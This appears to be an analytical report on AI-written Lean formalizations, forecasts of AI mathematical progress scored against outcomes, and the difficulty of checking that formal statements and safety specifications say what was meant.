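| June 2025 | A theorem of de Bruijn's | 3,500 | 1.9 million |
| September 2025 | Strong prime number theorem | 25,000 | 2.0 million |
| February 2026 | Sphere packing, including human code | about 200,000 | 2.2 million |
| August 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 2.3 million |

Mathlib grew by about a fifth while the formalizations grew 3,700-fold. Line counts are a crude measure, since machines write long-winded proofs and copy a lot. But even if only 8 million of the Fermat lines count, the increase is more than 2,000-fold. A forecaster who assumed that Mathlib would have to contain the theory first, and that it would keep adding about 400,000 lines a year, would have expected 13 million more lines to take over 30 years.

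Library size is more useful for predicting which statements people can write down. Buzzard's team set out to state recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without proving them. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* reports statements for only about 20% of the papers published there since 2020, and the team had to add many new definitions to Mathlib to get that far. Auguste Poiroux, who helped found Math, Inc., told Scientific American that Gauss could not yet formalize proofs in many areas because Lean lacked the building blocks.

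For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude wrote its own definitions of modular curves, Néron models and other objects that Mathlib lacked, adapting some from Buzzard's project. Missing definitions are therefore less of an obstacle than they were, at least where textbooks and papers describe the objects well and the final statement does not depend on the new definitions.

Safety specifications rarely meet either condition. Stating the theorem that a controller never lets a reactor overheat requires definitions of the controller, the reactor and "overheat", and a mistake in any of them changes what the proof shows. Min and colleagues report a similar problem in hardware verification, where mature tools usually handle the proofs and the bottleneck is writing the specification.

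### Reviewed and machine-written libraries

Mathlib accepts AI-written code only if the contributor discloses the use of AI and understands all of the code. By mid-2026 it had more than 2,600 contributions waiting. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses sending AI-written contributions to a separate library as one way to relieve the reviewers.

Tau Ceti is a library of this kind, supported by the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib. People write and review roadmaps for its contents. AI systems then write all the mathematical code and review one another's work, with instructions to look for mistranslated and empty statements. The organisers initially treat the library's definitions as untrustworthy. They hope to establish trust by proving many further theorems about each definition, because a wrong one should eventually turn out to lack a property that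 everyone expects.

That is a reasonable test for standard mathematical objects, because textbooks describe their expected properties. It would work less well for a definition that a safety team invented for a single system.

Prove2Me limits human review to a project's main theorem, the definitions behind it and a few milestones. The person in charge must confirm each one individually. To help people who cannot read Lean, an AI agent that has seen only the formal code translates it back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the result with the original. This saves a lot of reading but adds the risk that the agent mistranslates the code.

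| | Mathlib | Tau Ceti | The Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | Mostly people | AI | AI |
| Who reviews the statements | People | AI, following human roadmaps | AI, except the final theorem |
| Main aim | General, readable theory | A large reusable library | One theorem |

### Rechecking and reuse

A complete rebuild of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory, nearly 20 times as long as a rebuild of Mathlib. The rebuild uses about 563 core-hours, which would cost $28 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the estimated cost of writing the proof.

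A checker that receives the finished proof is faster than a rebuild, which spends much of its time reconstructing the proof from the instructions in the source files. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, several checkers checked all of Mathlib in one to eight minutes. Computing power is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from rechecking a large safety proof, although doing so would take more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

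Reusing machine-written proofs is harder. Buzzard thinks that machine-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon", and the many layers of the Fermat proof show that agents can build on their own work. But when Anthropic asked Claude what might keep the proof out of Mathlib, it listed serious problems. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The published files have no comments, and many of the results are too specialised for other uses. Claude suggested using parts of the code as a worked reference for people writing general versions for Mathlib.

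Keeping the proof up to date also takes a lot of work. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair. Mathematicians can leave a finished proof on an old version of Lean indefinitely, but a company that changes its AI system every few months would have to update its safety proof each time, because the old proof is about the old system. If each change broke a fifth of the files, upkeep could soon take more work than the first proof did.

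Machine-written code is getting better, though. Taylor found it extremely poor in February 2026 and dramatically improved by November. By then, one of his collaborators had put the core theory of their field, Banach lattices, into a library intended for reuse. That took two months, with AI writing the code and mathematicians deciding what it should contain.

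## What experts predicted and what happened

During the Fermat run, Claude's agents sometimes overestimated the remaining work by a factor of ten or more. People forecasting machine mathematics from outside have made errors just as large. Some of them gave a probability or a date, so their forecasts can be scored.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, argued about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in November 2021. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest "gets gold" at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold level in July 2025,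 at the last Olympiad the bet covered.

A Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. If *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is (*p* − *o*)². A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Christiano's forecast scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85 and Yudkowsky's (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71. Without a gold medal, the scores would have been 0.006 and 0.026. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, because someone who believes *p* but states *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* = *p*.

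Christiano proposed a different scale, on which Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 "bit" of credit for having given the outcome twice the probability Christiano did. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He also wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts from a 2022 tournament that covered the same event. The 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% on 12 July 2025, days before the news.

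| Forecaster | Date | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold traders | July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

All the forecasters gave gold less than a 50% chance. But this is a single event, and something with an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so the scores are weak evidence of how good each forecaster is in general.

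The Manifold price also reflected doubts about the rules. Early statements had confused "end of 2025" with "before the 2025 IMO", and the later deadline would have let a developer train a model on the published solutions. A stricter question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which still had an estimate of 15 August 2026 after closed systems had reached gold level.

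Christiano's second forecast shows how much wording can matter. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same four Olympiads. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but used problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The second exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. AlphaProof also exceeded the time limit. In 2025 the gold-level models all failed problem 6. The forecast scores 0.0016, which is almost perfect, although two systems solved every problem the year after it expired.

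### Benchmark scores and research milestones

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best score was then 6.9%. As he reports in *AI forecasting one year in*, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, from a result published that day. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until June 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic. He also paid a group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the score in 2026, and the 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast.

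In surveys, AI researchers predicted much later dates. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2016 when AI would "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". The median answer was 33.8 years, or 2050. AxiomProver proved all twelve problems on the December 2025 exam, though it finished four of them after time ran out.

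In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when an AI given a list of long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median answer was 27 years. However much humans contributed to the Riemann proof, AI had also settled other old problems by November 2026.

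The founders of Harmonic, which builds mathematical AI, also guessed dates in a podcast transcribed in *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*. They settled on 2024 for winning the Olympiad and "maybe 2029" for the Riemann hypothesis. In the table, winning means a gold-level score.

| Forecast | Predicted | Happened | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | December 2025 | about 290 too late |
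| Hypermind: more than 50% on MATH | June 2025 | June 2022 | 36 too late |
| 2023 survey: solve a long-standing problem | 2050 | by November 2026 | about 290 too late |
| Harmonic: win the Olympiad | 2024 | July 2025 | 12 too early |
| Harmonic: Riemann hypothesis | 2029 | November 2026 | 25 to 37 too late |

The survey dates are imprecise because the answers depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named years for given probabilities, and half gave probabilities for given years. For human-level AI in general, the median was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. Even allowing for an effect of that size, both mathematical forecasts would still be many years too late.

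It is harder to judge whether AI has reached a third milestone, which requires it to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top journals and to choose those theorems itself. The 2016 respondents expected this around 2059. The 2023 respondents expected it around 2045, five years before they expected AI to solve a long-standing problem. The actual order may be the reverse, because AI has solved famous problems that people had already stated, but it is still debatable whether it routinely chooses good new theorems by itself.

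According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in 2020 that computers should surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030, since they had surpassed them at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. The audience took this as a joke because it relied on only two data points. The paper calls the estimate conservative, but 2030 has not arrived, and "surpassing humans" could mean several things.

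Jacob Hilton, another AI researcher, made a more carefully defined forecast in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He expected that in the late 2020s or early 2030s, an AI would be able to answer a problem with a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. About a year later, he wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

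### Whether forecasters were late as a rule

Four of the five errors in the table are forecasts that were too late, but the table exaggerates this pattern. It can include a forecast of 2050 today only if the event came early. If another milestone predicted for 2050 arrives in 2070, nobody can count that error until then. The two surveys show that researchers' forecasts about mathematics can be decades too late, but not how often this happens.

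Forecasts for a fixed day are a fairer test because they can be checked on that day whatever happens. Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks for June 2022. Progress was much faster than predicted on MATH and on a broad exam, and somewhat faster on recognising actions in video. It was slower than predicted on adversarial CIFAR-10, the closest of the four to a test of a safety property, which measures whether an image classifier withstands deliberate attempts to fool it.

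Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

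Later short-term forecasts were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast of MATH performance a year ahead. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was "basically right" for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

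In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad and a 20% chance of writing a paper "from scratch" that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. AI solved the problem, so her first forecast has a Brier score of 0.04. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI had done the second "in spirit" by August, but critics doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Her second forecast scores 0.64 if the mathematics alone counts as writing a paper and 0.04 if it doesn't, so her average is either 0.34 or 0.04.

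People also tend to remember the forecasts that AI beat and forget those it fell short of. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. *Knowledge Collapse* describes progress on the other milestones as largely stalled until the 2010s. Survey forecasts have also slipped, but by less. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared predictions for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in later surveys, and found that the predicted dates had moved later for 15 of them. The predicted dates for the two mathematical milestones from 2016 moved earlier.

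Since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated AI on mathematical tasks with clear right answers. They were furthest off when they forecast many years ahead or had almost no trend to extrapolate. Christiano said that he had roughly no trend to extrapolate for the Olympiad. Where a trend existed, ignoring it made forecasts worse. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. One of two people who had bet on slow AI progress conceded in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his timelines "were simply too long" and that he had not noticed what past trends implied.

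### Questions still open

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet at 3:1 that AI would be unable by 2030 to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025, without human help and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Those odds make sense only for someone who puts AI's chance of success below 25%. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), by February 2026 he expected to lose and thought he had misjudged both existing and future models. His opponent, Besiroglu, runs a market on the bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (2025), which specifies number theory and at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt will decide who won.

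Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* has a stricter criterion. AI must be able to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists can, and the market is void if artificial general intelligence comes first. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) is about the timing of a prize for AI at the Olympiad.

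| Question | Value | Date of value |
|---|---|---|
| Annals-quality paper by March 2030 | 63% | April 2026 |
| Any problem a team of Fields medallists can solve, before 2030 | 19% | October 2025 |
| XTX main prize won in 2028 or later | 36% | July 2025 |

All three values predate the Riemann proof, and the first two would probably be higher today. A planner should check the current values before using any of them.

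Two personal forecasts give no probability. In *Forward looking*, Chenyang An predicts that by the end of 2026, which is this month, AI will write and check research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician. The prediction explicitly excludes formal proofs in systems like Lean. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told *Nature* that he hopes AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030 (Castelvecchi, 2026).

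### Predictions about specifications and adoption

Nearly all of these forecasts concern solving problems that someone else has stated. The 2016 survey included a milestone for writing sorting programs, but the AI would be given "a specification of what counts as a sorted list". None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey involves turning vague human requirements into a faithful formal specification.

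One survey task resembles building a world model. After spending time in a virtual world, the AI must write down the differential equations that govern it. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to do this in 2035. The task is much easier than modelling a hospital or a power grid, because a virtual world obeys its equations exactly.

Kleppmann's prediction of 8 December 2025 covers more of the work that safety plans need. He wrote that formal verification was "likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future". He expected the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications, and suspected that the culture of software engineering would soon limit adoption more than the technology would. He thought AI might also help write specifications, and called the danger of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk". The direction of his prediction looks right so far, but its error can't be calculated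 because he gave no probability, date or measure of "mainstream".

Any specification includes definitions, and in a post of 22 October 2025 Kevin Buzzard doubted that provers could help with research whose definitions they lacked. He may have been right about the provers of the time. Within ten months, Claude had supplied the missing definitions for Fermat's Last Theorem, though the literature already described those objects well. In July 2026 Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, was "very exciting".

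The Manifold market *Benchmark Gap #4* is meant to measure the delay between benchmark success and real use. Traders forecast how many months will pass between one model solving at least 95% of three benchmarks, including miniF2F and MATH, and a published mathematics paper crediting an AI as first or joint first author. In July 2025, the market's nine traders expected 37 months. The forecast concerns credit for research and does not cover whether companies will adopt formal verification.

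More than a dozen forecasts cover proving, but only three come close to covering specifications or adoption, and none gives both a probability and a date for faithful specifications. ARIA, a British research agency, had to redirect a whole programme after it misjudged one of its own forecasts. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on mathematics, but this pattern may not carry over to specifications, because the successes came on tasks with automatic or well-agreed grading. Cotra similarly notes that she chose her own milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favoured AI.

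A forecast about specifications could be as precise as the Olympiad bet. For example, a test could give an AI system written requirements for 100 unfamiliar programs and ask it to write a formal specification for each. Forecasters would then estimate the probability that, by 31 December 2028, an AI system will write at least 95 specifications that independent experts accept as correct and complete. The experts would have to agree on their standard beforehand and judge without knowing who wrote each specification. Repeating the test every year would give later forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

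## OpenAI's 722 papers and whether formal statements say what was meant

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many with AI-written Lean code. The release shows how far a formal statement can be from the theorem it accompanies, though nobody designed it as a test of faithfulness. The papers fall into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues count OpenAI as claiming to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

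### What the Lean code covers

Kevin Buzzard reports in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325. Later in the post he gives the number of theorems with Lean code as 290, which is 40% of 722. OpenAI's own figure was 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

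These counts probably differ because they cover different things and come from different days. The 719 manuscripts are presumably the 722 minus three that OpenAI withdrew, and the company said it would keep adding formalizations. There are also almost two papers per problem, so one piece of code may go with several papers. The 290 figure is the most useful here because Buzzard also says what the code for those theorems states.

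In about 38 of the 290 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. It seems to Buzzard that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. His example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that result impressive, but someone who saw only that the paper "has a Lean proof" would believe that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

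The 13% covers only cases where the main theorem is missing from the code. The other 252 statements could still contain subtler mistakes, so 13% is not the error rate for translation. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By 12 November, nobody had done this systematically, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

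Some of the statements are easy to check. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging.

The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none had Lean code. This is only weak evidence in favour of Lean code, because more than half of all the papers also lacked it and the three withdrawals had the same cause.

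### A false statement and a weak one

Buzzard recommends four checks for anyone who reads that a theorem "was checked in Lean". Three of them concern compiling the code, its axioms and the kernel. The other, which he puts first, is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. He illustrates it with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean, the second of which is:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

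This looks like the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3, but it is false because `ℕ` in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well-formed and false. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero fixes it.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version and someone would eventually find out why. As with the faulty PutnamBench statements, a mistake that makes the statement too easy is harder to catch. Suppose the repaired version also accidentally included the condition *a* = *b*. The theorem would then be that 2*aⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*, which is true and easy to prove, since otherwise the *n*th root of 2 would be a fraction. Lean would accept the proof, and the file could still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

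### Thousands of lines of definitions

The statement in Buzzard's Fermat example uses only whole numbers and powers, but the statements of other theorems depend on long chains of definitions, any of which could be wrong. The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to give another and each has an inverse. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups, which do not break down further. According to the classification, every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group, a member of one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

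The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalized it in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the result has 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations, counting both definitions and theorems.

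The statement of the classification takes only five lines, but its file in Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, imports over 250,000 lines from the rest of the library. About 5,600 of these are crucial because they define the terms in the statement. They include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib does not yet have. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. People can report mistakes in Tau Ceti, but AI systems make and review the repairs.

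The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs even more. A formal statement of it proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures uses over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, many of them for concepts that Mathlib lacks.

If a statement depends on *n* definitions, and each is independently right with probability *r*, all of them are right with probability *rⁿ*. At 11 lines per definition, which is only a guess, the classification would depend on about 500 definitions and the Hodge conjecture on about 900. With *r* = 0.999, the chance that all 500 are right is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

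| Definitions | Each 99% reliable | Each 99.9% reliable | Each 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 900 | 0.01% | 41% | 91% |

To be 99% sure that all 500 definitions are correct, a team would need an error rate of about one in 50,000. Real errors are correlated, since an AI that misunderstands one concept will probably get several related definitions wrong. For a given error rate, this makes a perfect set somewhat more likely than the table suggests. A second opinion from the same AI is also less valuable, because the AI may misunderstand the concept in the same way again.

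### Why a proof is evidence for the definitions

The table describes definitions that nobody has tested, but Axiom's have passed a demanding test, because Axiom's code proves the classification statement that uses them. Buzzard considers that proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong and described some other group, the real group would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The statement would then be false and could not have a valid proof.

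Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this helps. The prior chance that all the definitions are right is 61%. Let *q* be the chance that a statement with at least one wrong definition is provable anyway. If a correct statement is sure to get a proof, the chance that the definitions are right, given a proof, is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.39*q*). This is 76% if *q* is 0.5, 94% if *q* is 0.1, and over 99% if *q* is 0.01.

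The value of *q* depends on the kind of error. Removing a group from the list by mistake makes the theorem false, while adding one makes it easier to prove. If the definition of "Lie type" covered every finite group, the classification would have a one-line proof. An error that large is very unlikely because the proof took 43 million lines, but a definition that was slightly too broad could go unnoticed.

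Proving other expected consequences can catch this second kind of error. For example, the smallest sporadic group should have exactly 7,920 elements, and every group on the list should be simple. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) proves facts of this kind for 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and for eight infinite families. Where its definitions differ from those in Tau Ceti, someone would still have to prove that both describe the same groups.

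The proposed Hodge statement comes without a proof, so it lacks the strongest kind of evidence that the classification has. Proofs of smaller facts that experts expect to follow from the definitions can still provide some evidence.

Software teams can use the same method. A team whose only specification for a sorting program is "the output is in order" might try to prove from it that the output is always as long as the input. The attempt would fail, because a program that always returns the empty list also meets the specification, and the team would learn that the specification is incomplete. But this works only if the team thinks to check the length.

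### Whether the written proof matters

A formal proof can establish a theorem even if the accompanying paper contains a different argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so in their view the Lean proof gives no reason to trust the written argument. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. One is to produce any valid Lean proof of a formal statement that is already faithful. The other, which is much harder, is to translate every definition, statement and proof in a text without changing its meaning.

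Their criticism matters to anyone who wants to learn from the paper or build on its method. But if the Lean statement is faithful, the theorem is true regardless of what is in the paper. Axiom's work shows why a formal proof should sometimes depart from its source. Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one step of the classification. A faithful translation of that argument would not have compiled, so they took a different route.

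Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can correctly translate every possible mathematical text, because it would have to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. They rank this task on a scale of computational difficulty. The halting problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, is at level 1, and no program can solve it in every case. Resolving the ambiguities lies beyond every finite level of the scale. The result gives no error rate for ordinary texts. Individual cases of such problems can still be solvable, and engineers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

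In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to the whole release and name specification as one of three failings. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read, criticise, generalise and reuse it. They now argue that releasing hundreds of papers at once will exhaust limited human attention. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the results himself.

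The unread definitions in Tau Ceti support DeMillo and Lipton's point about attention, but formal proof greatly reduces how much people have to read. At one minute per line, an expert could read the 5,600 crucial lines in about 93 hours, whereas the whole proof would take 82 years of reading day and night. For a safety specification, 93 hours is a small amount of an expert's time. It is harder to ensure that a qualified person does the reading and repeats it whenever the definitions change.

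### Ways of measuring faithfulness

Researchers use four main methods to judge whether a formal statement says what its author meant.

| Method | What it requires | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Someone fluent in both the subject and the formal language | A gap that looks harmless |
| Proof of equivalence | A second formal version that people trust | A mistake in both versions |
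| Translation back into words | A person who compares the result with the original | A difference that the words hide |
| Test cases | Examples of right and wrong behaviour | Anything the examples leave out |

Proofs of equivalence work best for definitions. Two definitions of "sorted" agree if a machine can prove that they give the same answer for every list. The method is less reliable for complete theorems, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 = 2 imply each other because both are true. Testers therefore have to limit the proof to short steps that use one statement to derive the other.

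Translating a formal statement back into words can fail to reveal the error in Buzzard's example. A faithful translation of his faulty line would begin "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c*". Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, so they would read the translation as a correct version of Fermat's theorem and approve it.

Test cases give the clearest numbers. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, recommends measuring whether a specification is sound, meaning it never rejects correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. This sense of "sound" differs from the one used for proof checkers. To measure completeness, a tester alters correct outputs to make them wrong and counts how many the specification rejects.

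Lahiri applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification requires that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing in the result appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but it doesn't require the result to include every common element, so an empty result always satisfies it. The table uses the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], whose common elements are 2 and 3.

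| Result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], which is right | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 3, 3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 3, 5] | rejects | rejects |

The original rejects two of the four wrong results, so its completeness on this test is 50%. The corrected version scores 100%. In the full evaluation, automated measures found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two with copying errors that the experts had missed. So expert ratings, which people usually treat as the standard, contain errors. The score from test cases also depends on which wrong results the tester chooses. A tester who had tried only [2, 3, 3] and [2, 3, 5] would have given the original specification 100%.

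Error rates are hard to compare because each comes from a different task. In 2024, AlphaProof's translator mistranslated 40% of a sample of Olympiad problems. Aleph's corrections, which ended in August 2026, covered about 4% of PutnamBench, and specialists had written those statements by hand. The 13% in OpenAI's release measures missing theorems. None of these figures is a good estimate of how often a current AI system would misstate a safety requirement.

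### From theorems to software requirements

OpenAI's papers contain a written theorem to compare with the Lean code, whereas a software requirement is often a sentence or two that leaves most of the behaviour unstated. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user informally wants into specifications a computer can check. He distinguishes it from autoformalization, which starts from a complete text.

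Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another might want [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears more than once. Both readings are reasonable, so comparing a specification with the request cannot show which one the user meant. Only the user can decide, and Lahiri concludes that validating specifications is the central bottleneck.

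TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, checks with the user what a program should do. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and shows the user a possible output. The user says whether it is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that do not fit the answer. In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The effect was large, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also can't reveal a misinterpretation of the request that all the candidates share, because it relies on differences between them.

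More ambitious projects have succeeded where a detailed written standard exists. The 3DGen system turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications, and a verified compiler then produced programs that read those formats. This task is closer to formalizing a textbook than to interpreting a customer's request, because engineers had already debated the standards and written them down.

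Results on ordinary software are weaker. Language models wrote conditions from descriptions of code in large Java projects, and these conditions caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. Today's models would surely do better, but the remaining bugs violated none of the conditions.

Lahiri lists several problems that don't arise with short benchmark functions. Most programming work changes existing software, so the specification for a bug fix, for example, also has to include the behaviour that should stay the same. For some software, it is unclear what a specification would look like. Lahiri asks what a condition on the result would mean for a machine learning pipeline, a question close to the one safety teams face.

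### Whether faithfulness is keeping up with proving

In mathematics, faithfulness seems to have improved a great deal during 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a paper from May in which Meta said it had formalized 26 textbooks, and calls the result "riddled with errors". In September experts accepted the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November Axiom had also formalized the Stacks Project, a huge textbook of algebraic geometry, and independent experts told the magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's work.

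Comparing Meta's textbooks with Fermat's Last Theorem exaggerates the improvement. Every definition and theorem in a textbook has to be faithful, whereas the Fermat project had one final statement, which people supplied. The Stacks Project is a fairer comparison, and it suggests a real improvement within six months. But "satisfied" doesn't give an error rate, and the two projects may have had very different amounts of human supervision.

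Proving has improved in ways that are much easier to measure. Anthropic reported on 9 November that it had cut the time for the Fermat formalization from 11 days to 30 hours, making it nearly nine times as fast about two months after announcing the first run. There is no comparable figure for how the accuracy of the statements changed.

The two skills also improve through different kinds of feedback. A prover can make millions of attempts and learn from whether the kernel accepts each one. A system that learns to write faithful statements needs someone to say what was meant, or a substitute such as a set of tests. An AI system can produce much of this feedback itself when the expected facts are in textbooks, but for new software the feedback has to come from the users and designers.

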